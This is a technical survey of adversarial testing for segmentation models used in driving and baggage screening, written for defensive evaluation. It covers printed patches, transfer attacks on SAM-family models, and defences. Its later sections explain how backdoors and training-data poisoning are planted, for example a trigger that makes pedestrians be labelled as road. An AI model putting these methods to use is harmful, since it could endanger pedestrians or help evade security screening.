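An adversarial patch is a pattern that covers part of the scene and causes errors on many different images. Its designer can't know exactly how it will look to the camera, so the usual method, expectation over transformation (EOT), looks for a pattern that works well on average:

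best patch = the δ that maximises the average of L( f(x with t(δ) pasted in), y )

Here δ is the patch, x is an image, y is its correct labels, f is the model and L is the loss. The average is over many images and random transformations t, such as changes in brightness, size and position. The search increases the loss step by step, as PGD does, but at each step it pastes differently transformed copies of the patch into a batch of images and adds up their gradients.

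Suppose one patch makes the model mislabel 60% of pixels at one exact position but only 5% at each of nine others. Its average error rate is (60 + 9 × 5) / 10 = 10.5%. EOT optimizes the average, so it would select a second patch that causes 30% errors at all ten positions, even though the first causes twice as many errors at its best position.

The result depends on which transformations the designer includes. For their tests on stored Cityscapes images, Rossolini and colleagues added a little noise, scaled the patch between 80% and 120%, and moved it by up to half its own width or height from a central position. They kept the range of positions small because this made the search converge faster and more reliably. They included no slanted views, although a camera on a passing car captures a roadside poster at an angle.

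Their remedy is a "scene-specific" attack for one known billboard. The software uses the positions of the camera and the billboard to calculate where the billboard's corners fall in each image, then warps the patch to fit. This represents the angles correctly but requires a 3D model of the location.

Printers and cameras smooth out sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, so for printed patches the designers add a penalty for such differences to the loss. Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues (2022), in the *Supplementary material* to an earlier paper from the same group, call this penalty crucial for physical tests. A second penalty, for colours that a printer can't reproduce, was unnecessary in their experiments.

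### From stored images to a simulated street

*Evaluating the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, the earlier paper by Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues, compared patches made with and without EOT. The researchers pasted the patches into Cityscapes images, then put them on virtual billboards in CARLA, a driving simulator. The table shows mIoU for patches of 150 by 300 pixels. For each model, the simulator row gives the result from one of three scenes, the one where the scene-specific patch lowered mIoU the most compared with a random pattern.

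| Model and test | Random pattern | Patch without EOT | Patch with EOT | Scene-specific patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDRNet, stored images | 73% | 55% | 65% | not tested |
| DDRNet, simulator | 62% | 62% | 52% | 49% |
| BiSeNet, stored images | 63% | 39% | 45% | not tested |
| BiSeNet, simulator | 44% | 42% | 36% | 31% |
| ICNet, stored images | 70% | 54% | 58% | not tested |
| ICNet, simulator | 63% | 63% | 59% | 59% |

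The ranking of the patches reverses between stored images and the simulator. Patches made without EOT did the most damage on stored images, but in the simulator they lowered mIoU by at most 2 points more than a random pattern did, across all nine combinations of model and scene. A team that tested only its best digital patch in the simulator could wrongly conclude that physical attacks don't work.

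Even the scene-specific patches usually had little effect. Across the nine combinations, the median drop compared with a random pattern was 4 points. Rossolini and colleagues therefore tried two billboards, each as large as the original, and the median drop rose to 8 points. The largest drop was 16 points, for BiSeNet. The scene-specific patch beat the EOT patch in all nine combinations with two billboards, by 1 to 14 points, but in only four with one billboard.

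On stored images, splitting a patch in two could strengthen the attack even without extra area. One patch of 300 by 600 pixels reduced ICNet's mIoU to 43%, counting only pixels outside the patch, while two smaller patches with roughly the same total area reduced it to 21%. Part of this difference comes from covering the scene in two places, because two patches with random patterns also did more damage than one (an mIoU of 68%, against 75%). Testers should therefore consider streets with several posters, which are not unusual in towns.

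According to Nesti and colleagues, images from the CARLA simulator lack photographic realism, and its virtual camera adds no noise. The researchers had to retrain the models on simulated images, and the retrained models had an mIoU of only 47% to 64% on the three test scenes without any patch. The damage a patch does to these models may not predict the damage it would do to a model that works well. The researchers also kept the weather fixed.

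### The printed poster

For the physical test, the researchers collected 1,000 images by driving around their city with an action camera on the dashboard. They optimised a patch against ICNet on these images, printed it as a 1 by 2 metre poster and filmed it from an approaching car. The poster changed the labels over a noticeable area around it, but a random pattern of the same size didn't. Labels far from the poster stayed the same, and the effect grew as the car came closer.

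The footage had no hand-made labels, so Rossolini and colleagues compared the model's labels for each frame with its labels for a copy in which they had painted the poster white. In the earlier frames, the optimised pattern changed the labels of fewer than 15% of the pixels outside the poster. This measures how much the output changed, which may differ from how much worse it became.

Nesti and colleagues conclude that the attacks are notably less effective in the real world and question their practical relevance. Their real-world experiment is too small to settle the question, because it used only one model and one poster. The simulated billboards measured 3.75 by 7.5 metres, 14 times the area of the poster, so the poster's smaller size may explain some of the drop in effectiveness.

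A rough calculation shows how much size could matter. An object's width in the image is:

width in pixels = focal length in pixels × real width / distance

CARLA's standard camera has a 90-degree field of view, which for an image 2,048 pixels wide gives a focal length of 1,024 pixels. At a distance of about 26 metres, the billboard then appears 300 pixels wide, the same width as the smallest patch in the single-patch tests on stored images. The poster appears that wide only at about 7 metres. A car travelling at 50 km/h needs about 21 metres to process the image and stop, so it would already be too close to stop in time. In a camera with a narrower field of view, the poster would appear that wide from further away.

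The specification for the road vehicle allows the attacker an item 60 cm across and requires the model to produce a mask of the pedestrian by the time the vehicle is 30 metres away. At that distance, the item would be about 20 pixels wide with the same camera. None of these driving studies tested anything so small. The published results suggest that such an item is unlikely to ruin the segmentation of a whole street scene, but they don't establish whether it could make the model miss a pedestrian standing beside it.

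### Erasing pedestrians

Rossolini and colleagues also tried to make pedestrians disappear by getting the model to label their pixels as the nearest other object or surface. This was harder because the attack had to leave the rest of the scene unchanged.

When the researchers tuned a pair of patches separately for each image, the average IoU for pedestrians over 100 attacks fell from 48% to 19% on ICNet, from 56% to 30% on BiSeNet and from 65% to 26% on DDRNet. Patches meant to work on every image were much less effective. On the full validation set, they lowered pedestrian IoU from 76% to 73% on ICNet, from 85% to 70% on BiSeNet and from 89% to 88% on DDRNet.

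The second set of results is closer to a poster that stays up while different people walk past, and it is reassuring for two of the three models. BiSeNet's 15-point drop could mean that the model missed about 18% of pedestrians entirely, or that it missed some pixels at the edges of every pedestrian. Only a count of missed people would show which happened.

Relabelling the road as pavement was easier than erasing pedestrians. One universal attack reduced DDRNet's IoU for road from 98% to 12%, though ICNet's fell only to 94%. A car whose model labels the road as pavement might brake or swerve, so a test limited to erasing pedestrians would miss a serious failure.

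### Patches prepared on another model

All these attacks used the target model's own gradients. An attacker without access to those gradients would have to rely on a transfer attack. In *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, Shekhar, Devkota and colleagues (2025) made one patch for each of seven models and tried every patch on every model. Each patch was 200 by 200 pixels, or about 2% of the image.

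A patch lowered mIoU on the model it was made for by 3.5 points (ICNet) to 38.5 points (BiSeNetV2) compared with a random pattern. The drop never exceeded 0.3 points in the 42 pairings of a patch with a different model. Patches didn't transfer even between the small, medium and large versions of PIDNet.

This attack was too limited to prove that secret weights keep a car safe. Shekhar and colleagues optimised each patch against a single model and made no attempt to help it transfer. Their next goal is patches that work on several models at once, and a capable attacker would try the same. The researchers' version of EOT also transforms only the street image and then pastes an unchanged patch at the centre, so the experiment didn't test whether the patches would still work when printed and seen from a different viewpoint.

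Nesti and colleagues had mixed results when they tested DDRNet with patches made for other models. On Cityscapes, its mIoU was 71% with a random pattern of 200 by 400 pixels, 59% with a patch made for DDRNet, and 62% with patches made for ICNet or BiSeNet. The borrowed patches therefore lowered mIoU three-quarters as much as DDRNet's own. But they lowered the average share of each class's pixels that DDRNet found only from 80% to 79%, while its own patch lowered it to 69%. Perhaps the borrowed patches caused scattered false detections of rare classes, which would lower mIoU without making the model miss many pixels. In the simulator, patches made for other models lowered mIoU by at most one point.

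A specification that gives the attacker "a similar public model" should therefore require patches optimised on several public models together. If these also fail on the target, that is much stronger evidence that the target resists this kind of attack than the failure of a patch made for one model.

### How far the damage spreads

A poster is most dangerous if it changes labels in parts of the image that it doesn't cover. In their other experiment, Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues altered a small square at the centre of each image and measured accuracy outside it. Unlike a printed patch, the alteration was digital and faint. It changed each pixel value by at most 16/255 or 32/255 of the full range and was tuned to each image.

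The transformers, which had performed best under noise and snow, did worst against this attack. Altering a square of 100 by 100 pixels reduced accuracy in the rest of the image from 73% to 25% at the smaller budget and 17% at the larger. DeepLabv3 with a ResNet lost far less accuracy. The researchers attribute the difference to attention, which lets a transformer use distant parts of the image to interpret a damaged region but can also spread the effects of an attack. Shekhar and colleagues saw a similar pattern with patches. The errors stayed mostly near the patch in convolutional models but reached distant parts of the scene in SegFormer.

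The two families aren't sharply distinct. PSPNet is mainly convolutional but gathers context from the whole image, and an altered square of 200 by 200 pixels damaged it badly. The transformers were almost as vulnerable when the square was in the bottom-left corner as when it was in the middle, so keeping posters away from the middle of the view would hardly protect them.

As with changes to the whole image, one attack isn't enough to judge a model. Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues repeated the attack on the same square, each time aiming only at the pixels the model still labelled correctly. They counted a pixel as vulnerable if any of the attacks changed its label. For the SegFormer models, the loss of accuracy outside the square, relative to clean images, rose from about 60% after one attack to about 95% after five. The 95% combines the results of five altered images, and no single image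 did that much damage. The figure still matters for an attacker who cares about only one pedestrian and can choose whichever image works.

Choosing a model therefore involves a trade-off between handling poor viewing conditions and resisting attacks. The researchers averaged the outputs of a transformer and a convolutional model, and attacked the combination directly. With a suitable weighting, the pair kept most of the convolutional model's resistance to attack and made fewer errors under noise than that model alone. This comparison used only one kind of noise, so a developer would need to repeat it with rain, glare and blur. The developer would also have to run two models in the time available for one.

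### Physical objects in X-ray images

Printed patterns do not work against X-ray scanners, because an X-ray image shows how much radiation an object absorbs and reveals little about its surface. *X-Adv* (2023), the best-known physical study of X-ray screening, instead optimised the shape of small solid objects and searched for the positions in a bag where they would most disrupt detection. The objects made detection models miss prohibited items, both in tests on stored images and when real objects were sent through a commercial scanner.

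This is stronger physical evidence than one filmed poster because the test included the scanner's own optics, noise and image processing. But the models drew boxes around items in two-dimensional X-ray images, in which everything along the beam's path overlaps. A CT scanner separates objects in depth, and the software described earlier assigns a material to each voxel. *X-Adv* therefore doesn't show whether its objects would affect CT segmentation.

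For CT, a simulated test is better if it adds the virtual object to the scanner's raw readings and then reconstructs the image. This reproduces the streaks and blurring that a real object can cause elsewhere in the bag, which pasting the object into a finished scan leaves out. The team should check the simulation against scans of real bags before relying on it.

### A field-test plan

Field tests are slow and expensive. Rossolini and colleagues had trouble finding a street corner where the model worked well and they could film safely in traffic, and large, sharp prints on rigid boards cost a lot. A team should use digital and simulated tests to choose what to build. The plan below uses the vehicle's specification, with changes for the scanner where they matter.

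1. Measure the baseline. On a closed track, drive towards a dummy pedestrian with no poster present, in dry daylight, rain, low sun and darkness. For the scanner, pack ordinary bags with approved, inert test items.

2. Prepare candidates with the deployed weights and with several public models together. Vary the angle, distance, brightness and blur over the ranges that the real camera will encounter.

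3. Rank the candidates in a simulator and build the best ones. Include a few that ranked lower, because the order can change again between the simulator and the track.

4. Add two controls, a blank board and a board with a random pattern, both the same size as the patch and in the same place. In the scanner test, use ordinary permitted items of similar size and material.

5. Mix the runs in random order, so that a change in the light doesn't affect only one kind of board. Record the speed, distance, weather and camera settings for each run.

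6. Score each run by the specification's definition of a miss. The person scoring the runs shouldn't know which board was present.

7. Search for the worst permitted conditions, then start a fresh count for the specification's 300 approaches or 59 rebuilt bags. Different people should rebuild the bags, using more than one scanner of the same type.

8. Keep the raw sensor recordings, so that the team can run them through the next version of the software. Replayed recordings can reveal a new weakness cheaply, but they can't replace new runs after a change of camera or scanner.

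The controls help the team find the cause of a failure. Suppose the car misses the dummy in 9 of 300 approaches with the optimised poster, 8 with the random one and none without a poster. The car fails the test, but optimising the pattern made almost no difference. Any busy poster probably confuses the model, so ordinary advertisements could too. Hardening the model against one patch would not fix that problem.

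Both organisations should limit who can read the detailed results. A published summary can give the number of misses and the effort involved without describing a bag that got through.

A field test can be unrepresentative even if the team follows the plan. The cars may drive at walking pace, which gives the software many more frames to find the pedestrian than at 50 km/h. One person may pack all the bags, so the results of the 59 rebuilds partly reflect that person's habits. Testers may score single frames although the product combines frames over time, or score the camera alone although radar also controls the brakes. The specification allows for the radar separately, so the team must also check that the poster's location doesn't weaken the radar's view.

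A mismatch between tiers is another warning. If the model performs far worse in the simulator than on real streets even without a patch, the simulator poses a different problem from the real one. If the printed item covers far fewer pixels than the simulated one did, a weak result on the track is little evidence about the attack's strength. Averaging over the whole approach can also mislead, because hundreds of easy frames at close range can hide the few at 30 metres, where the braking decision had to be made.

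## Testing systems built on public models and outside training data

Anyone can download the weights of Meta's SAM models. A company that builds a product on them avoids training a large model from scratch, but a close copy of its product is then publicly available. An attacker can test attacks on that copy for months without querying the product or carrying a bag through a checkpoint.

Companies often adapt a large model by freezing its original weights and training a small add-on. *Robust SAM* (Long, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared several such methods on a version of SAM with 93.7 million parameters. One popular method, SAM-LoRA, trained only 144,000 parameters, about 0.15% as many. Apart from the add-on, a product made this way would match the public download.

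In *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on SAM and Its Downstream Models*, Xia, Yang and colleagues (2024) designed an attack on systems built on a public model. They altered images using only the public SAM, and these images also misled versions that other developers had fine-tuned for medical scans, shadows and camouflaged objects. The attack needed neither the fine-tuned weights nor the fine-tuning data.

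Someone may also have tampered with the public weights or outside data before the company received them. A test for altered images won't detect this, so tampering needs separate checks.

### Measuring transfer

In a transfer attack, the attacker prepares the image on a practice model and uses it on the target. Researchers usually report the resulting fall in the target's mIoU:

transfer loss = target's mIoU on unaltered images − target's mIoU on images prepared with the practice model

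For a product, the team should count the objects missed under a transfer attack, which uses images prepared on the public model. It should compare that count with the misses under random noise and under an attack on the product's own weights. Suppose a system misses 3 of 300 weapons under random noise, 90 under the transfer attack, and 210 under the attack on its own weights. Compared with noise, the transfer attack causes 87 extra misses and the attack on the weights causes 207, so an attacker with only the public model can cause about 42% as many extra misses as one with full access.

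*SegTrans* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested how well attacks transfer between conventional segmentation models, which have a fixed list of classes. It combined four designs with three backbones (the part of the network that extracts features from the image) and used each of the 12 models to attack all 12. The tests used 1,449 images from PASCAL VOC and 500 from Cityscapes, with a budget of 8/255.

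SegTrans is designed to stop the practice model from relying on context. A model may recognise a motorcycle partly because someone is riding it, and an attack tuned to that model's use of context may fail on a model that uses context differently. At each step, SegTrans divides the image into 16 cells, keeps a random rectangle in each and blacks out the rest. It does this five times and uses the gradients from all five versions to update the perturbation.

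The table shows the results on PASCAL VOC for one target, a DeepLabv3+ model with a ResNet-101 backbone. The model's mIoU on unaltered images was 75.6%.

| Design of practice model | MobileNet backbone | ResNet-50 backbone | ResNet-101 backbone |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | 40.6% | 13.0% | 2.1% |
| PSPNet | 41.9% | 17.5% | 16.1% |
| DeepLabv1 | 37.6% | 14.1% | 2.3% |
| DeepLabv3+ | 50.7% | 16.8% | 5.1% (the target itself) |

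The choice of practice model appears to matter in these figures, although Song and colleagues conclude that it has little effect. When the practice model shared the target's design but not its backbone, the attack left an mIoU of 16.8% or 50.7%. When it shared the backbone but not the design, the attack left as little as 2.1%, lower than when the attack used the target itself. The PSPNet target is the exception on PASCAL VOC, but on Cityscapes every practice model with its backbone did more damage than any without it. A vendor that keeps its design secret but uses a well-known public backbone may therefore be hiding the part that matters less to an attacker.

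SegTrans also beat older attacks. With an FCN practice model on a ResNet-50 backbone, plain PGD lowered the same target's mIoU by 37.9 points and SegTrans lowered it by 62.6. Judging by the published image-quality scores, SegTrans typically changed each pixel by about 7.5 brightness levels and PGD by about 3.3, although both had a limit of 8. Part of SegTrans's advantage may come from changing the images more.

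These results are much worse for the defender than those of the printed-patch experiments, in which patches made for one model had almost no effect on others. An attacker who can change every pixel has far more control over the input than one who can only add a patch. The team should therefore measure transfer separately for each kind of access in the specification.

### From SAM to SAM 2

The first attack on SAM, *Attack-SAM* (2023), altered each image separately. Zhang and colleagues compared SAM's masks before and after the attack. Ten steps of PGD at 8/255 lowered the average overlap from 1 to 0.05, while a single step lowered it only to 0.48.

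A year later, *DarkSAM* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2024) showed that one fixed pattern, called a universal perturbation, could work on many images. An attacker can compute the pattern once and add it to any image. DarkSAM prompts SAM at ten random places in an image and merges the resulting masks to find the foreground. It then lowers the foreground's scores, raises the background's, and distorts fine texture. The researchers made each pattern from 100 images, with pixel changes capped at 10/255 of the full range, and tested it on 2,000 images from each of four datasets.

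A pattern made from SAM's own training data lowered mIoU under point prompts from 77.2% to 0.1% on other images from that dataset and from 65.4% to 0.2% on ADE20K. Box prompts gave more protection. On COCO, a set of everyday photographs, the equivalent pattern lowered mIoU from 79.0% to 27.4%. Patterns made on SAM also worked on two of its variants, HQ-SAM and PerSAM.

*Vanish into Thin Air* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found that the DarkSAM attack cut SAM's performance by 98% on two video datasets but SAM 2's by only 22%. SAM 2 was harder to attack because it follows objects through video. It stores the user's prompt and features from earlier frames, and uses both to interpret the current frame.

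Their own attack, UAP-SAM2, also uses one fixed pattern. It disrupts the features of each frame and makes those of consecutive frames less similar, so SAM 2's memory becomes misleading. On the smallest SAM 2 model, it reduced average mIoU across three video datasets to 38%, compared with 59% for DarkSAM. Testing with DarkSAM alone would therefore have underestimated SAM 2's weakness.

### How SAM 3 decides that something is present

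For each phrase, SAM 3 proposes many candidate masks. Each candidate receives its own probability, and the model also estimates the probability that the image contains the named object at all. The final score is the product of the two:

score of a candidate = candidate's probability × probability that the concept is present

The software keeps candidates that score above a threshold, which was 0.5 in the main test below. Suppose the phrase is "bus", three buses have candidate probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80, and the presence probability is 0.98. Their scores are 0.93, 0.88 and 0.78, so SAM 3 marks all three. If an attack lowers the presence probability to 0.45, the scores drop to 0.43, 0.41 and 0.36, and SAM 3 marks none of them. No candidate can pass the threshold if the presence probability is 0.5 or less, however good its mask is.

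Wang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Universal Concept Disruption for SAM3 Image Segmentation*, built an attack around this score. Universal Concept Disruption (UCD) searches for one fixed pattern that does four things at once:

- lowers the final scores of the leading candidates
- shrinks their masks
- moves the masks away from those SAM 3 produced on the original image
- changes the image features that SAM 3 uses for every phrase

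The researchers made the pattern from 100 images with up to four phrases each. They tested it on five datasets, using 100 images from each and repeating the random selection three times. Their main measure was average precision (AP), which is higher when a model finds the objects, outlines them closely and ranks them above false alarms. At 8/255, UCD cut the average mask AP from 59.43 to 18.73. The fall was largest on OpenImages, from 75.85 to 21.23, and smallest on PhraseCut, where SAM 3 scored only 34.34 without the pattern.

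The presence probability was harder to exploit than one would expect from the formula. When the researchers targeted it alone, AP stayed at 57.34. Targeting only the candidates' own probabilities lowered AP to 37.45, and the full attack needed the product of both. Suppressing the presence probability can in principle remove every mask, but the researchers didn't find a single pattern that suppressed it reliably across images and phrases. This might be easier with a change tuned to one image, so a tester should try that separately.

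### A second attack on SAM 3

The other 2026 study, *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026), reports even greater damage. It presents AdvPCS, an attack designed to work whether the user gives a point, a box or a phrase. For each phrase, a language model writes similar phrases, and the attack concentrates on the one that SAM 3 recognises most strongly. It chooses difficult points and boxes in the same way. The attack pattern then has to lower the presence score and the candidates' scores, and disturb the memory that SAM 3 uses for video.

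| | UCD | AdvPCS |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | 8/255 | 10/255 |
| Material used to make the pattern | 100 images, two updates on each | 100 videos of 15 frames, or 1,500 single frames, 15 passes |
| Test material | 100 images from each of five datasets | 100 videos from each of four datasets, 15 frames per video |
| Main result | Mask AP from 59.43 to 18.73 on SAM 3 | Text-prompt mIoU from 70.2% to 4.6% on video and 78.4% to 4.0% on images, averaged over three models |
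| SAM 3.1 | Mask AP from 45.75 to 13.66, with the pattern made on SAM 3 | Text-prompt mIoU from 68.7% to 1.3% on video, with a pattern apparently made on SAM 3.1 |

The three models in the AdvPCS average are SAM 3, SAM 3.1 and a smaller relative called EfficientSAM3, which was the most resistant but still fell to 12.5% on video. The text-prompt result comes from a single dataset, SA-Co, which the researchers also used to make the pattern. On other datasets, they tested only point and box prompts. Box prompts were the most resistant in video. On YouTube clips, AdvPCS reduced SAM 3's mIoU to 39.6% with box prompts and 6.3% with point prompts.

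The UCD result for SAM 3.1 is the clearest evidence that upgrading the model may not protect a product. Wang and colleagues applied the pattern made for SAM 3 without changing it or using SAM 3.1's gradients, and AP fell by about 70%, compared with 68% on the original SAM 3. The two models are closely related, so this doesn't show that the pattern would work on an unrelated one.

The pattern also had some effect on later frames that did not contain it. When the researchers added it to the first frame of a 15-frame clip, mask AP on the 14 clean frames that followed fell by 4 points. When they added it to the first 14 frames, AP on the last, clean frame fell by 10 points. A video test should therefore also score the clean frames that follow an attack.

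Both attacks alter the digital image, which a smuggler can't do. A film over a car's lens would be too far out of focus to reproduce a precise pattern. These results matter most where outsiders supply the image file, as with an online service that accepts uploads, or where an attacker has compromised the link between camera and computer. Neither study tested printed objects, so a physical test of a SAM 3 product would have to start with the methods for patches.

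### When an old attack makes a new model look safe

Wang and colleagues also tried older attacks on SAM 3. DarkSAM, which had almost completely disabled the first SAM, left SAM 3's average AP at 59.52, slightly above the 59.43 for unaltered images. A vendor could therefore truthfully report that SAM 3 withstands a well-known attack, even though UCD cuts its AP by more than two-thirds at the same budget.

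This happened even though the researchers ran a new DarkSAM search on SAM 3 instead of reusing an old pattern. DarkSAM lowers mask values under point or box prompts, while SAM 3 must also predict whether a phrase applies. The AdvPCS study independently found that DarkSAM lowered SAM 3's average mIoU on video only from 77.7% to 73.7%.

An attack's age isn't a reliable guide to its strength, however. The 2024 attack by Xia and colleagues, from research on the first SAM, cut SAM 3's AP to 21.76, nearly as low as UCD did. It disrupts the image features instead of one output, and removing the part of UCD that does the same weakened UCD more than any other removal did. A team that ran several older attacks would have found SAM 3's weakness.

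The two studies' results for UAP-SAM2 conflict. In the UCD comparison, it barely affected SAM 3, leaving an AP of 56.82, but in the AdvPCS comparison it left an mIoU of 1.2% on SA-Co videos under text prompts. The budgets, datasets and measures differ, but the length of the search may matter most. Wang and colleagues gave every attack two updates on each of 100 images, while Zhou and colleagues made 15 passes over their material. The short search may partly explain why UAP-SAM2, and perhaps DarkSAM, looked weak in the UCD study.

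The same difference could explain why the studies' results differ at a budget of 4/255. UCD left an AP of 56.73, which looks almost safe, but AdvPCS lowered mIoU considerably. A vendor shouldn't cite the UCD result as evidence that 4/255 is a safe limit.

Before relying on an old attack, the team should reproduce its published result on the model it was designed for, to check that the code works. If the attack then fails on the new model, the team should find out which of that model's decisions the attack does not target, write a loss that includes them, and run the search for longer. For SAM 3, the loss should cover the final score, the masks and the shared features.

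### Defences for promptable models

Wang and colleagues tested three defences for SAM 3. One prompts the model for the same object in four ways, such as "bus" and "a photo of bus", and keeps masks with a high average score. It lowered average precision (AP) on unaltered images from 59.43 to 16.55, and the attack reduced that to 2.03. Another defence rejects objects whose masks or scores change abruptly between video frames. When the first frame was attacked, it reduced the loss in performance from 4.0 points to 2.5, but it lowered performance on clean video by 16 points.

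Their third defence fine-tunes the part of SAM 3 that scores the candidates, using both clean and attacked images. It kept AP on clean images at 60.62, but the original pattern still cut AP to 20.84. A new pattern that the researchers made for the defended model did less damage, leaving AP at 32.28. The search for the new pattern was therefore probably too weak, and the defended model's score should be the worse of the two results, 20.84.

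The AdvPCS study tried simpler defences. At the highest strength, adding spatter or changing the colour saturation lowered mIoU on clean images from about 70% to 40%, while mIoU on attacked images stayed below 15%. Pruning, which deletes some of the network's weights, ruined performance on clean images before it offered any protection.

Long and colleagues' defence for the first SAM, Robust SAM, changes very little of the network. It treats the weights of the last layers in the image encoder as a matrix W and splits it into three parts:

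W = U × P × Vᵀ

U and V describe patterns that the layers respond to, and P contains a strength for each pattern. The defence keeps U and V fixed and uses attacked images to train only the 512 strengths in P. This takes little compute and limits how much training can change the model's original behaviour.

The defence raised mIoU on PASCAL VOC from 6.4% to 35.0% against Long and colleagues' own attack at 16/255. On clean images with box prompts, it lowered mIoU from 87.1% to 80.9% on PASCAL VOC and from 94.0% to 74.0% on SAM's own training data. They trained the defence on PASCAL VOC, which may explain the smaller drop there. They don't report re-optimising an attack after adding the defence, so 35.0% is probably too optimistic. They also tested the defence only on the first SAM, so an operator can't assume that it would protect SAM 3, which makes decisions the first SAM didn't.

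### How a backdoor enters a segmentation model

An attacker who can change the training data can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is in view. For example, the model might label every pedestrian as road when a certain printed symbol is visible on a wall. The attacker then doesn't need to alter every later image.

To plant a backdoor, an attacker changes a small share of the training examples. They add a symbol to some street scenes and relabel the pedestrians in those scenes as road, leaving the other labels alone. Because the model is trained to match the labels it receives, it learns to mark pedestrians in ordinary scenes but to label them as road when the symbol is present. The model can follow both rules, so it performs normally on test images without the symbol.

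In *Influencer Backdoor Attack on Semantic Segmentation*, Lan, Gu and colleagues (2023) put the trigger on pixels outside the object they wanted to relabel. This works because a segmentation model uses a pixel's surroundings to label it, which is also why a patch can corrupt the labels in distant parts of a scene. Somebody could therefore leave the trigger near a pedestrian, who wouldn't have to wear or carry it.

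The model learns the effect more easily when the trigger is close to the victim in the training images, so Lan and colleagues placed it there. To make the trigger work from further away, they gave random labels to some pixels in the altered images, which pushed the model to use information from more of the scene. They tested the attack on PASCAL VOC and Cityscapes and in real scenes.

They used three scores:

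- **Attack success:** the share of the victim's pixels that receive the attacker's label when the trigger is present.
- **Accuracy elsewhere with the trigger:** the mIoU on the remaining pixels of the same images.
- **Accuracy without the trigger:** the ordinary mIoU on clean images.

An attacker wants all three scores to be high. Suppose a backdoored model scores 75% on clean images, the same as a model without a backdoor. With the trigger present, it still scores 74% on everything except pedestrians, but it labels 95% of pedestrian pixels "road". The first two scores look normal, and nobody can measure the attack success without the trigger.

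As in the patch tests, the team should count missed people and use a harmless object of the same size as a control. It should also vary the trigger's position, because a backdoor that works only when the trigger is within a metre of the victim poses a different risk from one that works from across the street.

### Backdoors in SAM and its successors

*BadSAM* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2023) extended the threat to promptable models. SAM performs poorly on some specialised tasks, so users look for customised versions, and an attacker can offer one with a backdoor. The researchers demonstrated this with a customised SAM for finding camouflaged objects. Their experiments, which they describe as preliminary, used one dataset. They show that the attack is possible but don't establish how well it would work elsewhere.

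SAM 2 seems harder to backdoor by the usual method. *Backdoor Attacks on Prompt-Driven Video Segmentation Foundation Models* (2025) found that adding a trigger to the training frames and changing their masks had almost no effect on models of this kind. The researchers then trained in two stages, first teaching the image encoder to give frames with the trigger a distinctive internal representation, then teaching the decoder to turn that representation into the attacker's mask. The two-stage attack worked with several types of prompt and left performance on clean video largely intact.

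The two-stage attack requires control of the training process, which someone who publishes a fine-tuned model would have but a dishonest labelling contractor normally wouldn't. The failure of the simple method therefore gives some reassurance about purchased labels but very little about downloaded weights. As with DarkSAM, a test that used only the older method would have made these models look safe.

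### Checking where the data came from

The team should begin with a record of who collected each image, who labelled it and who could change it afterwards. A cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file, shows whether the file has changed since someone recorded the code. Signed hashes can reveal that a contractor replaced images after approval, but not that the images were already bad at approval.

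Data from the web needs particular care because many large datasets are lists of web addresses, not collections of files. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found that some of these addresses belonged to expired domains that anyone could buy. For about $60, they could have controlled about 40,000 images, or 0.01% of a dataset of 400 million. Checking each image against a hash recorded when the list was made would expose such substitutions, but it would also reject harmless images that a website had resized or recompressed.

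Reviewers should also inspect a random sample of images and masks. Suppose an attacker has altered 1% of the training images and a reviewer notices half of the altered images they see. Each sampled image then gives the reviewer a 0.5% chance of detecting the attack. Inspecting 200 images would give a 63% chance, and inspecting 598 would give a 95% chance. If only 0.1% of the images were altered, a 95% chance would require inspecting about 6,000.

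These figures assume that the changes are noticeable. A pedestrian labelled as road is easy to spot, but an attacker may be able to plant a backdoor without wrong labels by altering the images so that the model learns a misleading association. Reviewers should therefore sample images of dangerous objects more heavily and look for unusual items that keep appearing beside them.

### Checking supplied weights and fine-tuned versions

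The team should compare the hash or signature of any downloaded weights with one that the developer published through a separate channel. It should also prefer a file format that can hold only numbers, because some older formats can run hidden code when software opens them. These steps guard against tampering after release, but neither would detect a backdoor introduced during the original training.

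Finding such a backdoor requires examining how the model behaves. One method searches for a small pattern that makes the model label one chosen class as another across many images. If one pair of classes needs a much smaller pattern than the rest, the model may have a backdoor for that pair. A street model with 19 classes has 19 × 18 = 342 ordered pairs to search. A complete search is impossible for SAM 3, which accepts an open-ended range of phrases, so the team has to concentrate on the confusions that matter, such as labeling a pedestrian as road. A model without a backdoor can also be vulnerable to a patch, so a small pattern is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that anyone planted a backdoor.

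The search may also miss triggers that aren't small patterns, such as a particular lighting effect or two ordinary objects side by side. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves, under standard assumptions from cryptography, that a dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor in a classifier so that no efficient test based only on the classifier's outputs can find it. This rules out a general certificate that a supplied model is clean, though it doesn't imply that real attackers hide backdoors this way.

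| Check | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes and signed records for data | Files replaced after approval | Data that was bad from the start |
| Inspection of sampled images and masks | Conspicuous wrong labels and repeated odd objects | Very rare changes and backdoors with correct labels |
| Hash or signature for weights | A file altered after release | A backdoor from the original training |
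| Ordinary accuracy test | General damage to the model | Almost any competent backdoor |
| Search for a trigger | Small patterns that swap chosen classes | Complex triggers and classes nobody searched |
| Fine-tuning on trusted data | Nothing directly, but it may weaken a backdoor | Backdoors in layers that stay frozen |

Fine-tuning a supplied model may not remove a backdoor. If a team trains only a small add-on, the supplied encoder's weights do not change, and a trigger response stored in them can survive. Training the whole network on trusted data is more likely to remove the response, but it takes more compute and can still fail. The team should run the trigger search on both the supplied model and the finished one, because the fine-tuning data could introduce another backdoor.

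The finished version also needs its own tests for altered images. Results for the public model don't carry over reliably, since fine-tuning can make a dangerous class easier or harder to erase from the output. The team should attack the product with images prepared on three models: the public original, a copy the team has fine-tuned on similar data, and the product itself. The fine-tuned copy simulates an attacker who knows what the product is for and has gathered suitable images. If images prepared on that copy do nearly as much damage as those prepared on the product, keeping the product's weights secret adds little protection.

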